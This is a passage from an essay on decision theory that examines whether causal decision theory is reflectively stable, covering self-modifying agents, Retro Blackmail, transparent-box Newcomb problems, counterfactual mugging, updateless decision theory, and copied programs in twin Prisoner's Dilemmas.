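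A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not replace it given the chance. CDT is unstable for an agent that expects even one Newcomb problem in which rewriting itself can influence the prediction. If the 6 p.m. predictor were the only one that evening, CDT would recommend two-boxing against it both before and after seven, and the agent would have no reason to change its decision rule. Son of CDT is stable even for an agent that expects both predictors.

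But a bad rule can be stable too. Arbital's example is an imaginary "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always selects the option that comes first alphabetically. Its followers would keep it if asked to choose between decision theories, because "Alphabetical" comes before "Causal".

### A prediction older than the agent

The early scan could also have happened before the agent could choose anything. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends two-boxing at every point after her birth. A lock is worth −$1,000 to her on every day of her life, whereas in the earlier version it lost its value only at noon. A parent who could select her genes and wanted her to be rich would have a causal reason to select for one-boxing. She never has such a reason herself, so if anyone "would have committed" her to one box, it could only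 have been someone else.

Perhaps the agent could escape this by evaluating complete policies, since the trouble seems to come from considering one act at a time. Everitt and colleagues prove that in their formal model this makes no difference to CDT. Their agent alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, may influence both what it does and what it observes. To evaluate an act causally, the agent supposes that it intervenes to perform the act, and it leaves its credences about the hidden state alone. It could instead suppose that it intervenes on every act its policy prescribes from now until the end of its life. For any history h and any next observation e, the two methods give the same probability:

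P(e | h, do(policy)) = P(e | h, do(next act)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, next act)

The sum runs over the hidden states s. To derive the equation from the whole policy, we multiply each hidden state's probability given h by the probabilities of the next observation and each one after it, then sum over every way the later observations could turn out. The probabilities of those later observations sum to 1 whatever the policy prescribes for later, so they drop out. The agent's future acts can't influence an earlier observation, and because the agent treats them as interventions, they give it no evidence about the hidden state either.

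EDT does not have this property. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent may have a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. It can see a doctor, where it loses 4 units of utility but is cured, or stay at home and perhaps meet a kitten later. If the agent uses only its next act as evidence, staying at home is worth about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. If it uses its whole policy, its plan not to pet any kitten is already evidence that it is healthy. Staying at home is then worth about −3.5, so it does that instead.

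A second example applies the result to Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Anyone who has signed does better with one box, and the predictor knows this. With 99% accuracy and a starting credence of one half that the box is full, CDT values the four policies as follows:

| Policy | Causal value |
|---|---|
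| Sign, then take one box | 700,000 |
| Sign, then take both boxes | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | 501,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | 500,000 |

CDT recommends signing the one-box contract, but only if the prediction has not yet been made. It ranks taking one box without a contract last, even though the agent ranks complete policies before acting. Merely planning to take one box does not raise the agent's credence that the box is full.

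This is consistent with the earlier comparison at nine in the morning, when CDT favored the one-box policy by $979,000, because that comparison assumed that the predictor could detect at noon that the agent had settled on a policy. Everitt and colleagues' model contains no such event. In their model, the agent influences the world only through its acts, so a policy can affect the prediction only through an earlier act, such as signing a contract. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether policies can matter to CDT, but it shows that evaluating policies is not enough. The choice of policy must itself causally affect the prediction, and it can't do so when the prediction is based on the 6 p.m. scan or on DNA taken at birth.

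### Retro Blackmail

In the cases so far, the CDT agent misses out on a prize. Soares and Fallenstein describe one in which other people can exploit it. They begin with an ordinary threat. A researcher who can perfectly predict a program from its source code approaches a program that has grown rich on the stock market. She has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A CDT program that foresaw this before she obtained its code would pay to bind itself to refuse, and she would then not release the virus.

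In Retro Blackmail, the blackmailer has the program's *original* code, from before it made any choices, and the program knows this. The program can rewrite itself after she obtains the code and before she decides whether to release the virus, and she allows for this in her prediction. The program must decide whether to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

CDT recommends against the patch. If the researcher releases the virus, the program loses $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. If she doesn't, the patch makes no difference. Her decision depends on what she works out from the original code, and nothing the program does now can change that code. If the program has credence r that she will release the virus, the patch lowers its expected wealth by r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that a program certain that her simulated copy of it would avoid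 the patch would pay $49 million to stop anyone installing it. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus and collects, whereas a program whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

Adopting the patch earlier wouldn't help, because even before the researcher has obtained anything, the program knows that she will work from code older than any of its decisions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that chooses a policy before taking its observations into account, but it has the same problem. This variant refuses the ordinary threat because it ranks policies as if the researcher had yet to respond to them. It still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the code she reads predates any choice the program could make.

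A committed two-boxer can accept this analysis. The program has no causal influence over the researcher's prediction, and the patch would only make its position worse if the virus came. But the case undermines the hope that we need not worry about CDT's faults because a capable CDT agent would repair them itself. The agent would repair a fault only if doing so had good effects given its current situation, and it would give something up to keep the other faults.

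Soares and Fallenstein would prefer a program that instead reasons that the copy the researcher is studying will consider the same patch and reach the same conclusion, so accepting the patch goes together with never receiving the threat. To make this precise, they need an account of what would be true if an algorithm produced an output it does not actually produce, and they say that nobody has a fully satisfactory one. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops a theory of this kind. It claims that the theory is reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know", which falls short of a proof.

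### Whether the successor would keep the cutoff

Yudkowsky's claim sounds more favorable to CDT agents. He argues that a CDT agent given the choice would imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems" rather than stay as it is. A timeless agent follows his timeless decision theory, an early member of the logical family, which treats a decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, for instance in a predictor's model of the agent.

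In the evening with two scans, if the agent can only keep CDT or one-box against everyone, it will switch to one-boxing, because p × 1,000,000 + 990,000 is more than p × 1,000,000 + 12,000. It would then imitate the timeless agent even against the early predictor. If it can also make an exception for that predictor, it will do so for the extra $1,000. If the early predictor is the only one it will meet, it is $1,000 better off keeping CDT. Whether it imitates a timeless agent therefore depends on which successors are available and which predictions it can still influence. It would do so for the money, and would adopt the alphabetical rule just as readily if that paid more.

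The same reasoning casts doubt on the cutoff, because CDT recommends whichever successor has the best effects, and that successor need not make an exception for earlier scans. Arbital's description is tentative too, presenting the cutoff as what logical decision theorists generally think the rule works out to. The exception is worth only $1,000 for each early game the agent expects to play. The agent should leave it out if it would cost more than that to write and run, or if other people would penalize the agent for having it. Suppose that at nine o'clock a trading partner inspects the successor's code and deals only with agents that one-box against everybody. The agent would then lose that deal because of the exception, and CDT counts this loss like any other.

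The successor might also be unable to tell which predictors scanned it early. By our own calculation, very few late scans are then needed to make one-boxing throughout the better policy. Let s be the share of its games in which the scan comes after the rewrite, and q the accuracy of the predictors. One-boxing in every game raises the chance of a full box from 1 − q to q in the late games, does nothing for the early ones, and gives up $1,000 each time. Compared with always two-boxing, it pays when

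s(2q − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

For a predictor that is right 99% of the time (q = 0.99), s has to exceed only about 0.1%, or roughly one late scan in 980 games. For a predictor that is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.5%.

An agent in this position also one-boxes against early predictors, and because they can foresee this, the agent collects from them too. In the evening with one scan of each kind, it would average $1,980,000, compared with $1,001,000 for an agent that can tell the predictors apart. Yet at seven, CDT would recommend paying $500 for a device that identifies the predictors, because the device would let the agent take an extra $1,000 from the early game. If the early predictor foresaw the purchase, the agent would average $1,000,500 for the evening.

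CDT therefore recommends the cutoff when the successor can recognize early scans, when exceptions require few resources, and when nobody rewards or punishes the agent for having them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a successor that keeps maximizing the target of time t. Their description also covers the other cases, since an agent that can't tell the predictors apart is still doing what ranked best at seven.

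### Trusting the choice of successor

Some people doubt that Son of CDT is useful to reason about. One complaint is that it is opaque. We understand CDT fairly well, but to predict what a self-modifying CDT agent will do, we have to work out what it will turn into and then how that less familiar agent behaves. The other complaint is that nobody has argued for the successor's rule on its own merits. The philosophical case for CDT supports choosing by causal effects, so it gives us no direct reason to favor an agent that sometimes ignores those effects and treats one moment in its history as special.

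One reply is that if we trust a CDT agent's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, which is only one of the many it will make. If we don't trust its decisions, we have a problem whether or not it can rewrite itself. On this view, we don't need to predict the successor in detail any more than we need to predict the agent's other choices.

The reply is right that choosing a successor is an ordinary decision, but this should not satisfy anyone who thinks CDT recommends taking the wrong number of boxes. The agent writes its exception at seven o'clock for the same reason that it would have taken both boxes, so anyone who rejects that reason at ten has no grounds to accept it three hours earlier.

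For a programmer who accepts CDT and is about to write the program, the reply is also less helpful than it seems. She chooses the code before any scan, so her choice can influence what the 6 p.m. predictor finds and what the blackmailing researcher reads. If she expects the program to meet such people, then under CDT she should write one that one-boxes against both predictors and refuses to pay. So if she follows CDT, she won't leave the choice of successor to a CDT agent.

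## Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box only because the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor did, so taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full. If she can see into that box, her choice gives her no new evidence about its contents, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Both theories then recommend abandoning a policy they would both have favored in advance.

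### A full box in plain view

Suppose both boxes are transparent. At noon the predictor works out what the agent would do if she saw a million dollars in the second box. If it expects her to take only that box, it puts the million in, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. It is right 99% of the time about agents of either kind. At six she looks at the boxes and chooses.

Her policy now has to cover two situations, a full box and an empty one. Assume, as before, that the policy she settles on at nine influences the forecast. CDT and EDT then agree about what the four policies are worth:

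| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value at nine |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | 990,010 |
| One box | One box | 990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 10,010 |

At six she sees the million, so she needs no probabilities to compare her options. Taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says the rational choice is to take both, since this guarantees her an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000.

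A CDT agent abandons the plan at noon, when she can no longer affect the forecast, whereas an EDT agent abandons it only when she looks in the boxes, and so would pay not to look. Suppose the boxes are behind a curtain, and the predictor foresees equally well whether she will open it and how many boxes she will take. If the EDT agent leaves the curtain closed and takes one box, she expects $990,000. She knows that if she opens it she will take both boxes, so she expects only $11,000 from opening it. At six she would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the curtain shut, although opening it doesn't change what is in the boxes. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because she will take both boxes anyway.

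Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, shows why it is awkward to one-box in the ordinary game but take both boxes when the money is visible. He borrows from Gary Drescher the idea of a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the box held, the friend would tell the agent that taking both would leave her richer. The one-boxer already knows this and takes one box anyway. Carlsmith also imagines that the boxes are in an attic. The agent carries the opaque box downstairs, opens it and finds the million, but she could still go back for the thousand. If she were someone who would go back, an accurate predictor who counts the second trip would probably have left the opaque box empty. To get the million, she has to be willing to leave the thousand behind even after seeing what the opaque box held.

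### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov posed a harder case in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A predictor that the agent knows is honest tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it is asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

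| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying costs her $100 and gets her nothing. This conflict doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *a* about payers and refusers alike, the paying policy is better in advance by 5,000(2*a* − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive when *a* exceeds 50.5%.

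An agent who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract under which she loses $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game and the result at the same time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay when asked, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

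One reader of Nesov's post proposed a more familiar version. A lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000, and it comes to your house while you are out. Your friend Bob buys you a ticket with his own money, and it loses. Some readers thought you would owe him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after. The cases also differ if Bob would have handed over the winnings even to a friend who wouldn't have repaid him. So people who would pay Bob may be responding to something missing from Nesov's case.

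The same conflict can arise without anyone announcing a prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob can't see her face, but he understands how she thinks. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, because *p* drops to 0. But if she has a policy of showing low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, *p* is always one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding is the better policy, but it costs her 25 cents when she holds a low card, and she benefits from it only when she draws a high one.

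### Where the argument for consistency breaks down

A plan chosen in advance normally still looks best when the time comes to act, as in the original orchard. But this holds only if what the agent does in one branch affects neither the payoffs in another branch nor the probabilities of the branches.

Counterfactual mugging violates the requirement about payoffs. The value of a policy there is

V(policy) = 0.5 × (payoff on tails) + 0.5 × (payoff on heads),

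and both payoffs depend on what the agent does on tails. Paying contributes −50 to the total through the tails term and 5,000 through the heads term. When she learns that the coin landed tails, conditionalization doubles the weight of the tails term and sets the weight of the heads term to zero. In the original orchard, updating on the warning also removed a branch, but her choice after a warning had no effect in that branch. Here, updating removes nearly everything that made paying worthwhile.

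The electricity company that rewarded growers for leaving their heaters off was running a small counterfactual mugging. A grower whose policy was to leave them off after a warning lost 30 on nights with a warning (probability 0.3) and earned 20 on nights without one (probability 0.7). The policy gained her 14 − 9 = 5 on average, but once she heard the warning, leaving the heaters off only cost her 30.

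With transparent boxes, the requirement about probabilities fails instead. The agent's chance of seeing a full box depends on what she would do if she saw one. Through that branch, one-boxing contributes 0.99 × 1,000,000 to the value of her policy, and two-boxing contributes 0.01 × 1,001,000. When she sees the million, she divides each figure by its own probability, which leaves 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,001,000 for two-boxing. In the orchard she divided both figures by the same number, so their order stayed the same. Here she divides by 0.99 and 0.01, and the order reverses because the difference between those probabilities was the only reason to favor one-boxing.

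In the transparent-box problem, an agent who takes one box can say that she sees a million dollars because she is the kind of person who takes one box, since people who would take both rarely see a full box. An agent who pays on tails in counterfactual mugging can't say anything similar, because the predictor asks everyone for $100 on tails, including people who will refuse. *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a related distinction between problems where deciding from an earlier standpoint leaves the agent better off in her actual situation and problems like counterfactual mugging, where the gains go to other possible selves she no longer believes in. To call paying the better policy, she has to keep using a probability for heads that she has since given up.

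### Whether the agent has stopped caring

Nesov describes this kind of change as a loss of values. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he suggests thinking of a CDT agent as not caring about events outside its future, in addition to being unable to influence them. As time passes, more events fall outside its future, and it stops caring about them. Rewriting its decision rule prevents further loss but doesn't restore the values it has already lost, because it no longer has them to pass on. On this reading, that is why Son of CDT ignores predictions made before it existed. We can extend the account to news. When the agent hears "tails", it stops giving any weight to what happens on heads, so it no longer cares about part of what it cared about that morning.

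On the rival reading, her utility function hasn't changed. She values money as much as she did in the morning, just as a gambler still values winning after his horse has lost, but she has since learned which world she is in.

Her refusal alone doesn't show whether she has stopped believing in the heads branch or stopped caring about it. She weights each branch by multiplying her probability for it by the importance she attaches to what happens there. If the product falls to zero, she makes the same choices whichever factor fell. On either reading, she has the same reason in the morning to bind her evening self, and in the evening she turns down a pill that would restore her earlier weighting, because it would lead her to pay $100.

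Suppose she learns the rules at nine, the predictor tosses the coin and makes its prediction at noon, and she hears the result at six. At one o'clock she still thinks heads has probability one half. But she can no longer influence the prediction, so CDT values a plan to pay on tails at −$50 and a plan to refuse at $0, and it already favors refusing. If we now offer her a ticket that pays $10,000 on heads, she will give almost $5,000 for it. She still cares what happens to her if the coin landed heads, and she still hopes the predictor expects her to pay, but she has lost her influence over the prediction. It is therefore misleading to say she has stopped caring, unless caring just means being willing to act for the sake of something, in which case that only restates her loss of influence.

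(An agent who follows EDT still favors paying at one o'clock, because her plan is evidence about the prediction. She changes her mind at six, and only because of the news.)

After six o'clock we can't use the ticket, because nobody who is certain of tails will buy it. But if the predictor came back at seven and admitted that it had misread the coin, which had landed heads, she would immediately want the $10,000 again. Ulysses, by contrast, would still have wanted to join the Sirens if someone had corrected his beliefs about the coastline. If better information restores a concern at once, a change in belief seems the more natural explanation for its disappearance.

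Nesov's reading looks more plausible if we compare her with an agent who pays. Both are certain that the coin landed tails, and both would decline an even bet on heads, since a policy of accepting such bets after hearing "tails" can only lose money. So a difference in belief can't explain why only one of them pays. If both also treat the prediction as varying with their choice, we can describe the difference between them with a number *k*, which is how much each values a dollar in the excluded branch relative to a dollar in the actual one. Paying $100 is worthwhile if *k* × 10,000 is more than 100, so *k* has to be above 0.01. If the prize were only $101, *k* would have to be above 0.99. An agent who updates in the usual way has a *k* of 0, and one who sticks to the morning's policy has a *k* of 1. Someone with a *k* of 0.5 would pay for a chance at $10,000 but not for a chance at $101. Her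 credence in heads would still be 0, so *k* looks like a measure of concern.

However, an agent who refuses need not have had this concern and lost it. In the morning, heads was still possible, and her credence of one half fully explains the weight she gave it. She may have cared about heads only in case it happened, or she may have cared about it regardless until she heard "tails". Either way, she would have paid the same price for a contract in the morning and refused in the evening. If she were a program, we could check whether the news changed an entry labeled "probability" or one labeled "utility", but a programmer could swap the labels without changing anything the program does. So for an agent who refuses, the choice between the two readings is largely verbal. Whether an agent should have a *k* above zero is a substantive question, and calling the change a loss of values doesn't answer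 it.

A recent forum discussion, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, concerns whether an agent can make sacrifices for excluded possibilities without holding strange beliefs about reality. One side holds that she must care about alternate realities or think that her own situation might be impossible. The other replies that she may have an ordinary view of what exists and count an act as good if it belongs to the strategy that does best overall. Causal decision theorists also consider acts they will not perform, without supposing that those acts happen somewhere. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a critic in the same discussion asks in what sense refusing is the winning strategy for an AI that is blackmailed as soon as it exists, since refusing will leave that AI worse off. The agent still needs a reason to evaluate acts by the strategy they belong to.

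She might have an ordinary reason to pay if the people who benefit are real. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss may leave a version of her who saw heads and got $10,000, and paying could be a kindness to that person. Nesov rules out this reason by supposing that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds. Carlsmith replaces the coin with a digit of pi that neither party has calculated, so that the other outcome is mathematically impossible.

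### Choosing without updating

In August 2009, a few months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai proposed a decision procedure under which the agent pays. *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. S has preferences about how certain other programs run. These programs represent the ways the world might be, and some of them call S. For each possible output, S works out how all those programs would run if it returned that output on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities its programmer gave it at the start.

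Under this procedure, S does not set a world's probability to zero when its observations rule that world out. If S's output on input X makes no difference in some world, that world adds the same amount to the value of every output, so S can ignore it. If the output does make a difference there, S still takes that world into account.

Counterfactual mugging involves two such worlds. The agent starts with $100. In the tails world, the predictor asks S for the $100. (Wei Dai has the predictor ask on heads, but we use tails.) In the heads world, the predictor calculates what S would do on tails and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that S would pay. If the prediction is correct, returning "pay" leaves the agent with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while returning "refuse" leaves it with $100 either way. S therefore pays, provided that returning "pay" makes the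 predictor sufficiently more likely to expect payment. Wei Dai leaves that judgment to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and says that how it should work is an open problem.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version that chooses a whole policy at once. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates for every policy f

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E ranges over possible outcomes, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements policy f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X) without calculating expected utility again. Soares and Fallenstein call this "policy selection" and explain that such theories are "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before updating on its observations.

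An updateless agent still uses its observations to look up what its policy prescribes. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. The policy with the best average score states 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Updating by conditionalization gives the same numbers because, as in the orchard, what the program states after one sequence of draws has no effect on its score after another.

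With the transparent boxes, an updateless agent takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't, which is the policy worth $990,010. It would not pay to keep the curtain shut, because seeing the money won't lead it to abandon the policy. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes this point against the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information, arguing that updateless choice stops information from harming them.

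An updateless agent therefore always ranks policies by their expected utility under its original probabilities. It still treats the predictor's forecast as varying with its policy, even after the forecast has been made. It may be certain that the coin landed tails and expect to lose $100 by paying, but it doesn't use that certainty to rank its policies.

According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. In Nesov's story, the agent never had the relevant state of mind, in which she knew about the game but not how the coin had landed. We have to construct that state of mind for her, and it isn't obvious which earlier probabilities to use.

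Whether paying is the better policy depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet, because others might reward refusing. Some readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Nesov's predictor otherwise. In advance, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega after meeting Nesov's predictor, but an updateless agent still has to consider how likely No-mega was beforehand. Defenders of the updateless approach reply that a predictor no one has reason to expect should be given very little probability, and that an equally unlikely predictor with the opposite habits would cancel its effect.

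A mathematical coin causes a different difficulty. Carlsmith's version uses a digit of pi, which the agent could calculate. If it does this before choosing its policy, it will know the other case is impossible and refuse to pay. But if it chooses its policy before thinking about anything, it won't understand the game. The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* identifies no clear line between thinking too much and thinking too little, and its author suspects that agents may want a different mechanism for such problems.

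A commenter on *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* doubts that updateless decision theory handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because the theory is incompatible with selfish goals. If an updateless agent makes a copy of itself, the original and the copy care equally about what happens to the original. An agent that cares only about "me" might reasonably deny that this includes the person who would have seen heads.

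### A loss the agent can see coming

The most direct objection to paying is that the agent knows it will leave her worse off. This objection rests on what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will give her should choose the one that gives her the most. An agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box violates this principle, and so does one who hands over $100 after tails. Ordinary one-boxers don't violate it, because they don't know what is in the opaque box.

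Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but not decisive. His attic example suggests that people who one-box in the ordinary game have already accepted much of what the principle forbids, since they know what they would do if they followed it and could see inside the boxes. This argument has force against someone who one-boxes and also accepts the principle, but a causal decision theorist does not one-box, so it gives her no reason to give the principle up.

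A symmetric version of the mugging is harder for the causal decision theorist to answer. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. Before asking, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. When the request comes, she knows exactly how much she has, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. If the predictor is reliable, someone who would always refuse gets nothing, while someone who would always pay ends up with $9,900. In the original mugging, defending payment on tails means weighing an actual loss of $100 against a gain that was possible only on heads. Here the payer comes out ahead whichever way the coin lands, so no such comparison is needed. The causal decision theorist can still say that each refusal saved $100 and that the predictor was rewarding a disposition, but she is certain to end up with less than the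 payers she accuses of throwing money away.

Carlsmith also thinks that much of the dispute may be verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. He suggests that the only remaining question is whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. This is plausible for an agent who has already decided what to do, but an agent who is still deciding whether to hand over the $100 needs to know whether to pay, whatever we call the act.

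Another reply is that a committed agent doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Jan Betley made this argument in a 2025 comment on Carlsmith's essay, discussing a traveler who has to pay for a rescue after it has taken place. If the traveler really did bind herself beforehand, Betley argued, paying is the only thing she can do when the time comes. She makes no decision, so a principle about decisions doesn't apply. Carlsmith called this a useful way to see the matter, but replied that we often don't think of commitments as removing choice. A person who keeps a promise, for instance, still chooses to keep it. He agreed that there is no violation if the commitment literally removes the choice, at least where the agent has already made the commitment.

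Those conditions separate a lock from acting as if bound. The contract that Nesov mentions wouldn't meet them either, because an agent who has signed it can still refuse and lose $1,000. The contract makes paying cheaper than refusing, so she can pay without violating the principle. But in Nesov's story she has no contract or lock and has never thought about the game before.

She could have prepared for the mugging without knowing its details. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines two firm believers in CDT who, without giving up that belief, commit themselves now for Newcomb's problem and every problem like it. If they can make the commitment hold, it will cover a mugging next year, because the predictor will examine them after the commitment has changed them. CDT recommends the commitment for its effects, provided they expect predictors like Nesov's to be more than about twice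 as common as predictors like No-mega. Someone who first considers the question when the predictor asks her for $100 is too late to benefit from committing, and CDT tells her to keep the money.

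## Copies and simulations of the agent

In the cases so far, the agent wants money for the same person in the morning and in the evening, and only its beliefs or its influence change. If someone copies the agent, "money for me" can refer to a different recipient afterward. The agent's goal can then change even though the agent would state it in the same words all day.

### One program in two rooms

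Suppose a program follows CDT and wants money only for itself. At noon, engineers will make a perfect copy of it, leaving the original in Room 1 and putting the copy in Room 2. At six, each program will either have the engineers send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000 for itself. Neither will learn the other's choice until both have chosen. Carlsmith uses these payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, which he finds the most convincing case against CDT.

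At nine the program can install a lock on its later choice, and the engineers will copy the lock along with everything else. The lock's value might seem to depend on whom the program expects to be after noon. It might identify only with the original or count its two successors equally.

| Choices at six | Original receives | Copy receives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
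| Only the copy sends | 1,001,000 | 0 | 500,500 |
| Only the original sends | 0 | 1,001,000 | 500,500 |
| Both keep | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On either view, locking both programs into sending is worth $999,000 more than letting both keep. (A program that identified only with the original would do slightly better by locking the copy alone.) So at nine, CDT recommends the lock.

Without a lock, the program in Room 1 can't affect what happens in Room 2, so keeping gains it $1,000 whatever the other program does. The same is true in Room 2, so both keep and each ends up with $1,000.

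Part of this is familiar from Newcomb's problem, because a step taken before noon would have influenced the other program's choice, but a decision at six does not. The programs' goals have also diverged, which would cause a conflict by itself.

### What "me" refers to

To see this, we can use a case that leaves out the question of influence. Suppose that after noon the engineers toss a coin to pick one of the two programs. That program can take $1,000 for itself or have the engineers pay $2,000 to the other. Only one program chooses, so there is no second choice that could match it, and nobody makes a prediction.

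In the morning, a program that counts its successors equally wants the chooser to give the money away, because this raises the successors' average expected payoff from $500 to $1,000. In the evening, the chooser has lost no influence, since it can still bring about either result. But it takes the $1,000 because it wants money for itself and no longer counts the program in the other room as itself. EDT also recommends taking the money, since doing so is not evidence of anything else that matters to the chooser.

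Both programs can know everything about their situation, including who is in which room, and still disagree about which outcome is better, so more information would not settle the disagreement. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, it was hard to say whether an agent who refused had stopped caring about heads or had only stopped believing in it.

The program's desire can also fairly be described as unchanged, because it has always wanted money for *itself* and has only learned which of two programs it is. But its ranking of possible worlds has changed. At nine it was indifferent between a world where the money goes to Room 1 and one where it goes to Room 2, and at six it isn't. A plan is normally still good when the time comes to carry it out only if that ranking stays the same. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz considers only ideally rational agents with "stable basic desires".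 Whether the two programs qualify depends on whether we identify a desire by its wording or by the ranking of worlds it produces.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a more obvious change of goal. Fernando would like to bind himself now to giving 10% of his pension payments to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His goal in retirement would have to be worded differently from his goal now, whereas the morning's goal could be worded exactly the same way for each of the two programs.

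For a program, the outcome depends on how the programmer wrote the selfish goal. If the goal is to maximize payments to "this machine", the phrase will refer to the copy's own machine once the engineers copy the code there. If the goal names the original's account by number, both programs will work for that account, so the copy will send the million and the original will keep its $1,000. This is what a program that identified only with the original wanted in the morning. If the goal covers every program descended from the one running at nine, both will send. CDT recommends this to each of them at six without any lock, because each causes a gain of $1,000,000 to the pair at a cost of $1,000.

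A program whose goal refers to "this machine" therefore has a reason to rewrite that goal before noon. It needs to add only a little concern for the other program, since both will send if each values a dollar in the other room at more than a tenth of a cent in its own. After noon, the rewrite would only make a program give up $1,000 it wants to keep, so it would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the change.

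### Twins who always choose alike

Carlsmith thinks the twins should send the money even if neither cares about the other and neither has a lock. His twins are deterministic programs in identical simulated rooms, receiving identical inputs, so they must press the same button unless a computer malfunctions. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's whiteboard, however far apart they are. He concludes that each twin in effect controls what the other does without causing it.

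Suppose a twin is 99% confident that the other will keep the $1,000. CDT then values keeping at $11,000 and sending at $10,000. Carlsmith objects that a twin who sends is wrong to expect only $10,000, because its copy will have sent too. He says this argument is as good after the copying as before, so he isn't merely recommending a commitment that will look foolish later.

A commenter on his essay questions the idea that only matching outcomes are possible. If both twins keep the money, their program was always going to do this with those inputs, so it was also impossible for both of them to send. Asking what would have happened had one of them sent therefore assumes a contradiction, from which we can prove either that the other would have sent or that it would have kept.

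Impossibility alone doesn't settle which conditionals a twin should use in deciding. Mismatched choices and the matching pair that won't occur are both impossible, but a twin who is still deciding can rule out only the mismatches. It knows that the choices will match but not which choice they will both make. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still deny that a choice should be judged by what it reveals about the other twin's choice. The twin case therefore seems to count against her position, but it doesn't show that the position is inconsistent.

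Carlsmith's argument doesn't require exact copies. He would still send if the twins wore different-colored hats, or if the engineers had changed the copy's values so that it wanted paperclips while he wanted a flourishing world, as long as their choices stayed closely correlated and mutual cooperation was valuable enough. He is less sure about a case where one twin sees a light showing that the other has already chosen, because the other twin saw no such light and some people reason differently once they know the other choice has been made.

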